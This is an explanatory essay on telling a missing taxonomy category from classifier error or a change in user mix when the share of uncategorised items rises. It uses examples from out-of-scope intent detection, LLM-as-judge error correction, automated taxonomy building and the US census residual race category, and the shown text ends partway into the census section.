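# Telling a missing category from classifier error or a change in users

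## Three reasons why more items fall outside the categories

People often monitor artificial intelligence (AI) systems by sorting items into categories and counting them. A company may sort requests to its chatbot by topic, and a researcher may sort patterns of activity inside a neural network by the concept each pattern represents. Both use a list of categories written in advance, and both eventually find items that fit none of them.

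The share of items that fall outside the categories can rise for three reasons. The list may lack a category, the classifier may be making more mistakes than it used to, or different people may now be using the system and bringing different requests. The rise looks the same in each case, but the response differs. The first case calls for a new category, the second for a better classifier, and the third for a note that the users have changed.

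### Categories, classifiers and leftovers

A *taxonomy* is a fixed list of defined categories for sorting items. The *classifier* is whatever sorts them, usually a model but sometimes a person. The *residual category* holds items that fit no other category and is usually called something like "other", "none" or "out of scope".

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) sorts students' ChatGPT prompts into five uses (explaining a concept, summarising a reading, drafting text, proofreading, editing), with "Other" for anything else. A student's request for a quiz on the reading fits none of the five definitions. If such requests keep coming, the list has a *taxonomy gap*, which is a kind of item that occurs in the data but that no category's definition covers. Not every leftover item indicates a gap. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) has a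 separate "unclear" category for messages such as "hello", which could belong to any topic, so adding another topic would not help classify them.

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise one concept in those numbers. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. Each probe gives a value between 0 and 1, and a value above 0.5 counts as a sign of the concept. A passage about grief should score below 0.5 on all four probes, which would put it in an unnamed residual category with every other passage that sets off no probe.

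Four percentages describe how well a taxonomy and its classifier fit the data. The *out-of-category rate* is the share of all items that the classifier puts in the residual category, and it is the only one of the four that can be calculated from the classifier's output alone. The *uncovered share* is the share of all items that no category covers, wherever the classifier puts them. The *detection rate* is the share of uncovered items that the classifier puts in the residual category. The *false residual rate* is the share of covered items that it wrongly puts there.

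Measuring the last two requires items with known answers. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) measures both for models that answer questions about images. One test adds "None of the above" to a question whose right answer is still on the list, so choosing it is a false residual error. The other removes the right answer, leaving "None of the above" as the only valid choice. On this second test, using pictures of dogs and no class names in the options, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 3.8% right, a detection rate close to zero.

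### How an item becomes residual

The most direct way to let a classifier mark an item as outside the categories is to include "none of these" among the options. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) tested this in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* on 762 customer requests, 144 of which matched no listed intent. They mainly tested decision models, which write no text and only choose one option from a list, giving a probability for each option. Eight of the nine caught between 6% and 27% of the requests without a matching intent. The ninth, Google's Gemini-Decision-1, caught 86.8%. A model can miss most of these requests and still classify the other requests very well. TypeSafe AI's decision model Jev correctly classified 92.1% of the requests with a matching intent but caught only 21.5% of those without one.

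The same version of Jev did far better on other data. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested it on CLINC150, a public collection of requests with 150 intents and an out-of-scope option. Jev caught 77.6% of the out-of-scope requests, and 94.1% of the requests it marked as out of scope were. Their accuracy figures imply a false residual rate of about 1%. So a detection rate from a public benchmark may be a poor guide to the rate on a team's own traffic.

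An explicit label also allows a less obvious error. A category usually has a short name, such as "billing", and a written definition. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) reports that models given both can follow the name over the definition, while a model never given the name shows no such effect. Items that a definition covers may then be left out of their category, even if the taxonomy is well designed.

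The second route is a confidence threshold. The classifier gives each category a probability, and any item whose best category scores below, say, 0.7 goes to the residual category. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019) describes this as the more general rule because it needs no examples of uncovered requests and works with any model that produces a probability. But the threshold can be taken at face value only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that a modern image network's average confidence was well above its accuracy. Such overconfidence lowers the detection rate, because uncovered items score above the threshold and go into named categories, while underconfidence raises the false residual rate, because covered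 items score below it. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) cites Nandakishore's finding that a decision model was underconfident throughout and that a fixed threshold missed its error target.

Better calibration on covered items would not be enough to tell whether a category is missing. The probabilities over the listed categories add up to 100% even when the right category is missing, so a high probability only means that one listed category scored above the others. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) looked at diagnostic cases where the correct diagnosis was not among the candidates. A threshold of 0.90 would still have let a forced answer through for six of the nine model configurations. In the contact-centre data of Laskar and colleagues, Jev made 14 intent errors with a confidence of at least 0.9, and in 12 of them it assigned an intent to a request that had none.

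Third, an item can fall outside the categories because it is too far from the known examples. The classifier turns each item into a point in a space of numbers and compares it with the points of known examples. In the virtual-assistant system of *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (2023), a request far from its nearest known example gets a lower confidence score and may end up out of scope. Distance can miss new kinds of items, because a classifier learns only the features it needs for its own categories. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network placed the dogs among the cats, because its training had not required it to learn what distinguishes the two. A standard distance measure separated dogs from the known classes with a score of 0.537, where 0.5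 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Distance can also mislead when an item from an existing category looks unfamiliar. A cartoon of a cat is still a cat, but it may lie far from every photograph of one. Both the dog and the cartoon are instances of *distribution shift*, which is any difference between the data a classifier was built on and the data it now receives, but only the dog needs a new category. The length of an item's list of numbers, treated as a vector, can also distort the distance. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that this length varies strongly between and within classes, which makes new classes harder to detect.

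### Where the rate comes from

All these errors enter the out-of-category rate through two numbers, the detection rate and the false residual rate. The users enter through the size of each group. Put together:

*out-of-category rate = sum over user groups of: group share × [uncovered share × detection rate + (1 − uncovered share) × false residual rate]*

The first product in the brackets represents uncovered items that the classifier catches, and the second represents covered items that it wrongly rejects. Within a single group, this is the standard equation for a measurement with errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives it for language models that grade other models' answers. Solving the equation for the true rate corrects the measured rate for known errors.

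The out-of-category rate can be rewritten as *false residual rate + uncovered share × (detection rate − false residual rate)*. With a detection rate of 90% and a false residual rate of 2%, one extra percentage point of uncovered items adds 0.88 points to the out-of-category rate. With a detection rate of 20%, about Jev's rate on the contact-centre requests, it adds only 0.18 points, so a gap could double in size and hardly change the out-of-category rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) similarly concludes that when an automated check on transaction agents misses most defects, a reported defect rate near zero gives almost no information about the true rate.

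### One rise with four possible causes

For example, a chatbot might have two groups of users, developers who send 80% of the requests and casual users who send 20%. The share of requests that fit no category is 1% for developers and 5% for casual users, or 1.8% overall. The classifier's detection rate is 90% and its false residual rate is 2% for both groups.

The out-of-category rate is 1% × 90% + 99% × 2%, or 2.9%, for developers and 5% × 90% + 95% × 2%, or 6.4%, for casual users. Weighting these by 80% and 20% gives an overall rate of 3.6%. Some months later the overall rate is 5.0%, and any of the following would produce it.

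(a) The gap widens. The uncovered share rises by 1.6 points in each group, from 1.8% to 3.4% overall.

(b) The classifier gets worse. Its false residual rate rises from 2% to 3.44%, and nothing else changes.

(c) Casual users grow from 20% to 60% of the traffic. Each group asks for exactly what it asked for before.

(d) The share of casual users grows, and the classifier has always misclassified their items more often than developers' items. This variant starts from different rates. The uncovered share is 1.8% in both groups, but the false residual rate is 1.1% for developers and 5.6% for casual users. The overall rate again starts at 3.6%, and it reaches 5.0% when the share of casual users grows from 20% to 52%.

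| | Developers' rate | Casual users' rate | Overall rate | Share of residual items that are truly uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of (a), (b) and (c) | 2.9% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 45% |
| (a) Gap widens | 4.3% | 7.8% | 5.0% | 61% |
| (b) Classifier gets worse | 4.3% | 7.8% | 5.0% | 32% |
| (c) More casual users, with an old gap | 2.9% | 6.4% | 5.0% | 61% |
| Start of (d) | 2.7% | 7.1% | 3.6% | 45% |
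| (d) More casual users, whom the classifier misreads | 2.7% | 7.1% | 5.0% | 32% |

Two checks separate the four. The first is to compute the rate within each group. If only the total has moved, the rise is a *composition change*: a change in an overall rate that comes from groups growing or shrinking while each group's rate stays the same. (Real data often mix composition and within-group changes, and there are standard ways to split a rise into these two parts.) But within-group rates don't distinguish a wider gap from a worse classifier. In the table, each group's figures are the same under either cause.

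The other check is to read the items left outside the categories. An *audit sample* consists of randomly drawn items that people label without seeing the classifier's answer. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which treats its classifier of security incidents as a measuring instrument, explains that labellers should work blind because the reference labels would otherwise inherit the classifier's mistakes. In its own check, between 13% and 93% of the incidents that the classifier assigned to a category belonged there, depending on the category.

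In the chatbot example, people label a sample of residual items and count those that no category really covers. At the start, the share is 45%. It rises to about 61% if the gap has widened or if more users now come from the group with the larger gap, and falls to about 32% if the extra items are classifier errors. A sample of a hundred items gives the share only to within about ten percentage points, so a team that wants to tell 45% from 32% should label several hundred.

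### When the causes coincide

When casual users with an old gap come to make up most of the traffic, the rise in uncategorised requests has two causes. The mix of users has changed, though nobody's habits have and the classifier works as before. A category is also missing, because five per cent of casual users' requests never had one, and nobody minded while those users were a fifth of the traffic. The right response may well be to add the category, even though nothing new has appeared in the data. A team that attributes the rise only to the change in users will leave the category missing.

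A change in users can also combine with classifier error, when the classifier misreads the newcomers. There are good reasons to expect this in practice. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) describes such shifts as a known problem for calibration, so a threshold that suited the old users may not suit the new ones. Error rates measured on one group also may not hold for another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies error rates from comparisons that involve AI reviewers to comparisons between human reviewers, and calls this "a plausible but untested assumption".

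An improved classifier can also raise the out-of-category rate, and both checks can then wrongly point to a widening gap, because the example holds the detection rate fixed at 90%. Suppose a company replaces a classifier that catches 20% of uncovered requests with one that catches 90%, while the users and their requests stay the same. With the example's other starting values, the out-of-category rate rises from 2.3% to 3.6%. It rises within both groups, and the truly uncovered part of the residual category grows from 15% to 45%. A widening gap would produce the same pattern. To tell the two apart, the team can use *double coding*, which means classifying the same items with both the old and the new classifier to see how much of the increase comes from the switch.

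An audit that samples only residual items misses uncovered items that the classifier forced into a named category, so finding those takes a second sample from all items. A high share of uncovered items also does not prove that a single category is missing. Sixty uncovered requests could all be for a quiz, or they could have nothing in common.

The *repair test* adds the supposedly missing category and checks whether the residual items move into it and belong together. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes a similar test on a language model's internal concepts. Many tools that translate a model's internal activity into words read out one word fragment at a time, so "black hole" may appear only as "black". Template Lens, a tool for whole concepts, works from a fixed list of 38,400. The researchers tested it on 2,400 prompts, each of which required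 an unstated concept. The list contained only 25.7% of those concepts, and the tool ranked the right one in its top ten for 20% to 24% of the prompts, depending on the model. When the researchers added the right concept to the list, that share rose to between 68% and 81%. Gaps in the list therefore caused most of the failures, and the scoring caused those that remained, on 19% to 32% of the prompts. The test is harder to run in live monitoring, where the right concept to add isn't given.

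Some systems don't diagnose why items fall outside the categories. *ATLAS* (Lu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which automatically builds a taxonomy of software projects on GitHub, treats every project its classifier leaves unassigned as evidence of a missing category. It then adds categories, rewrites definitions or rebuilds that part of the taxonomy. On a benchmark of 2,001 projects, 296 fell short of a final category without these revisions and 2 with them. But emptying the residual category is only half of the repair test, because a system could also do that by writing new categories around its classifier's mistakes. Lu and colleagues checked the other half separately. A language model judged that 91% of the projects belonged where the classifier had put them, and a second model, from a different company, put the figure at 85%.

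### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Adding an unnecessary category breaks comparison over time, because items move into it from neighbouring categories, whose shares then fall with no change in what people do. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, reuses the 24 topics of an earlier large-scale report so that readers can compare the two sets of figures. It departs from the earlier report in one place, where it narrows the definition of "Expressing" and adds an "Other" category for the rest, so readers can no longer compare the two shares of "Expressing" directly.

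The opposite mistake, blaming the classifier when a category is missing, is harder to undo. The team asks annotators to put the leftover items in the nearest existing category, then retrains the classifier on those labels. Machine-learning researchers call such labels open-set noise. *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* (2018) set out the problem, in which an item's label is wrong and the correct label is not on the list. *Open set label noise learning with robust sample selection and margin-guided module* (2025) gives the example of a leopard labeled "cat". A classifier trained on such data will keep labeling leopards as cats, with growing confidence.

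The monitoring figures then improve. Suppose the gap in the chatbot example has widened to 3.4% of all requests, and retraining cuts the detection rate from 90% to 10%. The out-of-category rate falls from 5.0% to 2.3%, which is lower than before the gap widened, even though 3.4% of requests still have no category.

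## Out-of-scope requests in text classifiers

A virtual assistant can do a fixed set of jobs, such as reporting a bank balance or setting an alarm, and its classifier must identify which one a user wants. Each job is an *intent*, and a request that matches no intent is *out of scope*. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson et al., 2019) introduced CLINC150, a public collection of 22,500 short requests that each belong to one of 150 intents and 1,200 that belong to none. Every request is labeled, so anyone can calculate a classifier's detection rate and false residual rate.

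Crowd workers wrote the requests. They wrote some of the out-of-scope ones by mistake, when they were trying to write a request for a listed intent. The rest came from prompts on other topics. Only about 69% of the requests written for those prompts were out of scope, so someone who knew all 150 intents had to check each one. Out-of-scope requests such as "How are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom" look like ordinary requests.

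Classifiers in 2019 recognised the listed intents well but were much worse at detecting out-of-scope requests. BERT, a leading language model at the time, classified 96.9% of in-scope requests correctly but detected only 40.3% of out-of-scope requests after training on 100 out-of-scope examples. With 250 examples, it detected 59.2%. The best detection rate in any of the tests was 66%.

### A taxonomy written by language models

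In *Agentic Clustering*, Löwe and Silcock (2026) reached a much higher detection rate without any labelled examples. Their system writes its own list of categories from a collection of texts and then sorts the texts into them. They tested it on 5,500 CLINC150 requests, 4,500 in scope and 1,000 out of scope.

Several language models build the list. Six or seven "proposers" read random samples and draft categories, and a "synthesizer" merges the drafts. An "auditor" then takes requests that no model has read yet and gives each one a category with a confidence from 1 to 5, or the label "none". If the auditor is often unsure about a category, or a "critic" finds a flaw in the list, an "investigator" searches the collection and recommends adding, removing, merging, splitting or rewriting categories. A coordinating model normally ends the process when the critic has no serious objection, more than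 85% of the audited requests have a category, and every category has a mean confidence of at least 4. It also ends the process if the last two or three changes brought no improvement.

A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, then classifies every request separately. Its input includes each category's name and description, plus an "Out of scope" option, but no example requests. In the run that Löwe and Silcock examine in detail, it labeled as out of scope 891 of the 1,000 out-of-scope requests (a detection rate of 89.1%) and 96 of the 4,500 covered ones (a false residual rate of 2.1%).

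The system had some advantages that a monitoring team might not have. Löwe and Silcock gave it a target range for the number of categories, within 20% of the true 150, and told it that some requests would fit no category. It also wrote its categories from the same requests it later classified, whereas a monitoring team applies an old list to new requests.

### What the errors consist of

Löwe and Silcock trace the errors to a few recurring causes, with examples but no counts. One is a category description that is too narrow. "How can i unfreeze my bank account" belongs to the benchmark's intent for blocked accounts, but the system's own description of that category covered only people asking *why* their account was blocked, so the classifier labeled the request out of scope. The classifier followed the description correctly, so the remedy is to widen it. Retraining would not help, and a new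 category for unfreezing accounts would split one intent in two.

A classifier may also mark a request as out of scope because it reads an indirect request literally. A user who tells an assistant "sorry i missed that" wants it to repeat itself, and CLINC150 has an intent for this. The classifier treated the words as an apology and found no category for apologies. The category and its description may be fine in this case, and the error is in the classifier.

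Errors in the other direction lower the detection rate. They occur when the classifier puts a request in a category that covers only similar requests. It put "what is the cashback rate for my credit card" in the category for rewards account balances, although a rate is not a balance. It also put a request to restart a newspaper delivery under orders, and its explanation described that category as only the "closest" fit.

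Some of the disagreements counted as errors are labelling mistakes in the benchmark. CLINC150 labels "give me the weather forecast for today" as out of scope even though it has a weather intent. It also labels five requests to change the name on a credit card account as PIN changes, and three about a lost school report card as lost bank cards. If those eight requests are among the 96 apparent errors, as the discussion implies, the false residual rate drops from 2.1% to 2.0%.

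### Correcting the rate for known errors

A team that knows its classifier's two error rates can work back from the observed out-of-category rate to the true uncovered share. For a single group of users, subtracting the false residual rate from both sides of the earlier formula and dividing by the gap between the two error rates gives

*true rate = (observed rate − false residual rate) / (detection rate − false residual rate)*

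Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a calibration set, a sample of items with known correct labels, to estimate the error rates the correction requires.

With the CLINC150 figures, an observed rate of 5% implies a true rate of (5 − 2.13) / (89.1 − 2.13), or about 3.3%. The table applies the same error rates to other true rates.

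| True uncovered share | Observed out-of-category rate | Share of residual items that are errors |
|---|---|---|
| 18.2% (the CLINC150 test requests) | 17.9% | 10% |
| 5% | 6.5% | 31% |
| 3.3% | 5.0% | 41% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 70% |

As uncovered requests become rarer, errors make up a larger share of the residual category, because the false residual rate applies to all the covered requests. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are uncovered. The classifier would catch 89 of them and wrongly reject 211 of the other 9,900, so about 70% of the residual items would be mistakes. The problem is less visible in the benchmark because nearly a fifth of its test requests are out of scope. A team that moves the classifier from CLINC150 to ordinary traffic may find that most residual items already have a category, even though the classifier works as well as before.

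The corrected figure of 3.3% is also imprecise. The false residual rate is based on 96 errors in 4,500 requests, so it is uncertain by about 0.4 percentage points either way. This alone means the corrected figure could be anywhere from 2.8% to 3.8%.

A poor classifier makes the corrected rate less reliable, because the correction divides by the gap between the detection rate and the false residual rate. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) warns that small errors in the inputs grow large when this gap is narrow, and treats a gap of 0.44 as narrow enough to matter. The CLINC150 classifier has a gap of 0.87, so an error of half a percentage point in the observed rate becomes about 0.6 points in the corrected one. Suppose instead that a classifier has a detection rate of 21.5%, as Jev does on the contact-centre requests, and a false residual rate of 2%. The gap is then 0.195, and the same error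 becomes 2.6 points.

The correction can even produce an impossible, negative rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to estimate how often language models recommend titles that are not in a shop's catalogue. For one catalogue, MovieLens, the labelled sample held only three such titles, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

### When the error rates have moved

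The correction works well when the true rate changes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* varied the true rate while keeping the error rates fixed, and the correction's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points. But the correction takes the two error rates as given, so a team can reuse old error rates on new data only if the classifier still makes errors at those rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls this condition the judge-invariance assumption.

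Suppose the true rate stays at 3.3% and the false residual rate doubles, from 2.1% to 4.3%. The observed rate rises from 5.0% to 7.1%. If the team corrects it with the old error rates, it gets 5.7% and concludes that uncovered requests have become much more common, although their true rate hasn't changed. This is a serious limitation for diagnosis, because the team is often trying to find out whether the classifier has got worse.

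New kinds of request can also change the error rates. The detection rate is an average over the uncovered requests in the calibration set. If a new kind closely resembles an existing category, the classifier will miss it more often than the old kinds, and the correction will understate how common it is. So the team needs fresh labels from the period in question for requests both inside and outside the residual category.

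### Double coding on a frozen sample

If the team has replaced its classifier, it can measure the effect of the switch without human labels by running the old and new classifiers on the same random sample of old requests. Because the requests are identical, any difference in the out-of-category rate must come from the classifiers.

For example, the old classifier put 3.6% of requests in the residual category in March, and the new one put 5.0% there in June. The team ran the new classifier on 2,000 saved March requests, and it put 4.6% of them in the residual category. The switch therefore accounts for about 1.0 of the 1.4 points. The remaining 0.4 points come from the June requests, either because more of them fit no existing category or because the new classifier is less accurate on them.

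Comparing the classifiers on the same requests also makes the estimate more precise. If the new classifier moves 40 of the 2,000 requests into the residual category and 20 out of it, the net change is 1.0 percentage point, give or take about 0.8. With two separate samples of 2,000 requests, the uncertainty would be about 1.2 points because the samples themselves would differ.

A language model can also change its answer even when its version hasn't changed. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) ran each model ten times on the same texts and counted the texts whose label changed at least once. For GPT-OSS-20B, this happened on 41% of the texts that human labellers disagreed about and 11% of those they agreed about. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 6% and 1%. A team should therefore also run the old classifier twice on the same requests, to see how many labels change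 when nothing else has.

Double coding shows that two classifiers differ, but the team needs labels to tell which one is right. It also requires the old classifier, or at least its stored answers, and a company that rents its model from a supplier may lose access to old versions. If the classifier has not changed, double coding finds no difference, even when new users phrase familiar requests in ways the classifier gets wrong. A frozen March sample can't reveal that problem because it contains no June requests. The team can partly address this by double coding a June sample too, which also shows how each version classifies any new kinds of request.

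### How far labels move when the inputs stay the same

Recent studies suggest that a change of classifier is likely enough to be worth checking for early. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave successive versions of three language models the same machine-learning research proposals and the same instructions. Between 37% and 59% of the proposals ranked in the top 30% changed between versions, depending on the model. The worst case was Mistral-Small, whose version 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so a quick look at its answers would have missed the fault. On code reviews, the same version still distinguished good work from bad. Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new version with about 200 calls on the team's own kind of material before putting it into use.

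*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five version updates on the same student essays. The average score shifted by 19 to 133 points, up in some updates and down in others. The largest shift was about two-thirds of a grade step on each of five criteria. So a team cannot assume that newer models are stricter and adjust for that.

Both studies concern scores, and a shift in scores changes an out-of-category rate only if it moves items across a cutoff. Updates can also have little effect on overall accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points in accuracy, and none of the nine comparisons was statistically significant. But two equally accurate versions can make different mistakes, so the residual category can change even when accuracy does not.

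There is less evidence on labels themselves. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) asked six models, twenty times each, which of two business descriptions was more likely to succeed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed on 35% of the answers, and two versions of Gemini agreed on 75%. Rewording the question without changing its meaning shifted the answers by up to 28 percentage points. These effects are large, but they come from a preliminary draft and a single pair of texts, which may have been unusually hard to choose between.

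Other studies find the same sensitivity to wording across more material. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) compared labels from prompts that meant the same thing and found that agreement between them varied by more than 40%. Labels from two inaccurate prompts matched on up to 71% of the texts, so close agreement between prompts doesn't show that their labels are correct. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measured how often such choices lead to a wrong statistical conclusion. Across 37 labelling tasks and 18 models, the risk was still 31% for the largest models, and ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology.

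Adding or removing categories can also change how a classifier treats requests that fit none of them. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) reports that shortening the list of candidate intents for the same conversations improved out-of-scope detection for all the models and raised overall accuracy by 8% to 12% for two of them.

Classifiers that use a confidence threshold can also give inconsistent results. When Camuffo and colleagues asked GPT-4o one question a hundred times, the probability it gave to the same answer ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. A cutoff of 0.8 would therefore put that item in the residual category on some runs and not on others. Retraining can have a bigger effect. In the CLINC150 tests, the chatbot platform Rasa caught 31.2% of out-of-scope requests with a threshold when it had 100 training examples per intent. With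 50 examples per intent and a newly chosen threshold, it caught 1.0% of the same requests.

### Reading the leftovers as a diagnosis

After ruling out a change of classifier, a team still has to decide whether its leftover items need a new category. ATLAS, Lu and colleagues' system for sorting software projects, automates this decision. At each branch of its category tree, one model reads a sample of 80 projects, chooses a principle for dividing them (the *splitting dimension*), such as how people deploy the software, and writes the categories. A second model then gives each project a category with a confidence score, or "null" if none fits.

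Lu and colleagues take a null label as a sign of a missing category, or *coverage gap*. They take low confidence as a sign of an *ambiguous definition*, meaning that categories overlap and the right one is unclear.

The system responds to null labels in steps, starting with the least disruptive. It first adds categories for the unplaced projects. If the share of null labels doesn't fall, it rewrites the definitions. If that fails too, it replaces the splitting dimension and reclassifies every project. When fewer than half of the projects are unplaced, it isn't allowed to replace the dimension, so it adds categories instead.

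This order makes sense for saving money, since each step requires more reclassification than the one before, but it is less reliable as a diagnosis. Lu and colleagues don't separately test whether null labels indicate gaps. The examples from *Agentic Clustering* allow a rough check, and both readings have exceptions.

A request can get a null label even when a suitable category exists. The request to unfreeze a bank account got one because the category was poorly described, and "sorry i missed that" got one because the classifier misread it. ATLAS would first try to add categories for both.

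Low confidence can indicate a missing category. On a collection of bank customers' questions, Löwe and Silcock's system began with categories for forgotten PINs, blocked PINs and first PINs, but none for customers who wanted to change a working PIN. The auditor put those questions in the nearest PIN category with a confidence of 2 or 3, rather than labelling them "none". ATLAS counts only null labels as failures, so a gap like this would not trigger its revisions.

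The same collection has a case that fits the ATLAS reading. The system had misread a complaint about "cash back" as one about a loyalty reward, and created a category for it. The auditor's mean confidence for that category was 2.4 out of 5. A search found at least 15 customers whose cash machine had paid out the wrong amount, and none who had asked about loyalty rewards. After the system rewrote the definition, confidence rose to between 4.3 and 4.75. Across the two cases, low confidence accompanied both a missing category and a bad definition, and only reading the questions showed which problem was present.

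### Why a falling null rate is not enough

ATLAS judges each revision by whether the null rate falls. This is a weak test, partly because after adding a category, the procedure reclassifies only the projects that had not fit any category. All other projects keep their categories, so the null rate can only fall or stay the same.

A new category can also lower the null rate by absorbing requests the classifier misread. In the earlier case, 211 of the 300 residual requests already had a category, so a model that writes a new category to fit the residual requests would mostly be working from the classifier's mistakes. It might well produce "unfreezing an account". The category would look sound, because its requests belong together and the classifier assigns them with confidence. The null rate would fall, although the taxonomy needed only a wider description of the existing category for blocked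 accounts.

On a larger scale, another run of *Agentic Clustering* similarly treated the out-of-scope requests in CLINC150 as a gap in the taxonomy and created categories such as general knowledge and household how-to. The classifier then assigned 711 of the 1,000 out-of-scope requests to named categories, compared with 109 in the run described earlier, so the detection rate fell from 89.1% to 28.9% on identical requests. The stopping rule may have contributed to this, since it requires more than 85% of requests to be placed in a category and a perfect taxonomy of CLINC150 would place only 81.8%.

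A team has to decide what its list of categories is for before it can say that one is missing. The benchmark counts all 711 assignments as errors because the assistant has no function for answering trivia, but a company that wants to know what its users ask for would probably want a general-knowledge category.

In the evaluation of ATLAS, 90.2% of projects were judged to be in the right category without the revisions and 91% with them, so placing nearly 300 more projects did not visibly lower the overall quality. But these figures are averages over two separately built taxonomies, and they do not show how many of the newly placed projects had needed a new category.

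### What a repair test needs

For a repair test to be convincing, people should check an audit sample of the residual items against the full definitions of the existing categories before adding a new one. If most of the items already fit an existing category, a new category is the wrong repair. The team should also test whether rewriting the nearest definition would place the same items. In the PIN case, the investigator found 40 questions about changing a PIN, none of which involved a forgotten, blocked or first PIN. Broadening one of those definitions to include them would have mixed two different needs, so a new category was the better choice.

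After adding the category, the team should reclassify every item, including those that already had a category, to see which ones the new category takes from its neighbours. It should also test the category on items that weren't used to write it. The PIN category passed this test when all 14 new questions about changing a PIN in later audits went to it with a confidence of 5. In the final classification it held 34 questions, all about changing a PIN.

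Another repair failed on new items. In a collection of online discussion posts, the same system split a vague category for US politics into three, based on 18 posts. In the next audit, most of the posts meant for the new foreign-policy category went into other categories, and the system merged the new category back into the one for US law.

A repair can fail even when the category is right. The system also merged the categories for three blockchain platforms, because two of them had very few question titles. Those two categories were real, but fewer than half of their titles named the platform. The classifier could not recover information missing from the titles. A team in that position needs more context for each item before it drops the category.

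Adding a decoy, a plausible category that should attract almost nothing, also helps. The length of the category list can itself affect out-of-scope detection, so some of the fall in the residual category may have nothing to do with the new category's content. Zhang and Yang used a similar control when they gave models extra facts about each proposal. Irrelevant facts in the same format had about as much effect as relevant ones, so the format explained the small change they saw. If a decoy reduces the residual category as much as the real candidate does, the reduction is not evidence that a category was missing.

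A classifier can label every item under the old category list, the new list and the list with the decoy, so the results can be compared item by item. People can rarely answer the same form afresh under several lists, which is why the US Census Bureau tested new race categories in a randomised trial.

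## The US census and the growth of "Some Other Race"

Every ten years the US Census Bureau sorts the country's population by race. Its form lists White, Black or African American, American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, and Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander, followed by a residual category, "Some Other Race". People may mark more than one. A separate question asks whether they are Hispanic or Latino. The 2010 and 2020 censuses treated this as an ethnicity, so a Hispanic person could be of any race. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House agency, set these rules in 1997.

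The number of people counted as "Some Other Race", the census's residual category, more than doubled between 2010 and 2020. A missing category, a change in the classifier and a change in the population all contributed. The case is useful because the Census Bureau documented its changes to the form and the coding, and had tested a fix on about 1.2 million households before the 2020 count.

| Millions of people | 2010 | 2020 | Change |
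|---|---|---|---|
| Some Other Race alone | 19.1 | 27.9 | +46% |
| Some Other Race with another race | 2.6 | 22.0 | +733% |
| Some Other Race, alone or with another | 21.7 | 49.9 | +129% |
| Two or more races | 9.0 | 33.8 | +276% |

These counts come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census Illuminates Racial and Ethnic Composition of the Country* (2021), except the 2010 figures in the second and third rows, which are calculated from its growth rates. Between 2010 and 2020, Some Other Race rose from about 7.0% of the population to 15.1%, and two or more races rose from 2.9% to 10.2%. The two increases overlap heavily because people recorded as both White and Some Other Race count in each, and that group grew by 17.6 million. Of the 49.9 million people counted in Some Other Race in 2020, 45.3 million were Hispanic.

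### What population growth explains

Between 2010 and 2020, the Hispanic population grew by 23% and the rest of the population by 4.3%. In 2010 the Bureau recorded about 37% of Hispanic people as Some Other Race alone, compared with roughly 0.2% of everyone else, so the category would have grown even if nobody had changed their answers.

In the published counts, the Hispanic share of the population rose from 16.3% in 2010 to 18.7% in 2020. If Hispanic and non-Hispanic people had each been recorded as Some Other Race alone at their 2010 rates, this shift would have raised that category's share by about 0.9 percentage points. The actual rise was 2.2 points, so the change in composition accounts for around 40% of it. The change accounts for at most 1.0 point of the whole residual category's 8.1-point growth, and about 0.1 point of the 7.3-point growth in two or more races. Nearly all the multiracial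 increase happened within the Hispanic and non-Hispanic groups. Among Hispanic people, the share recorded under two or more races rose from 6.0% to 32.7%.

This calculation assumes that the Bureau identified Hispanic people the same way in both years, which is not quite true. Starr and Pao (2024), in *The Multiracial Complication*, point out that in 2020 the Bureau counted some people as Hispanic because they listed a Latin American origin under race, even though they had said they were not Hispanic. Some of the group's apparent growth may therefore come from the classifier too.

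### What changed in the form and the coding

The list of major races stayed the same. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Improvements to the 2020 Census Race and Hispanic Origin Question Designs* (2021) describes the changes to the rest of the race question.

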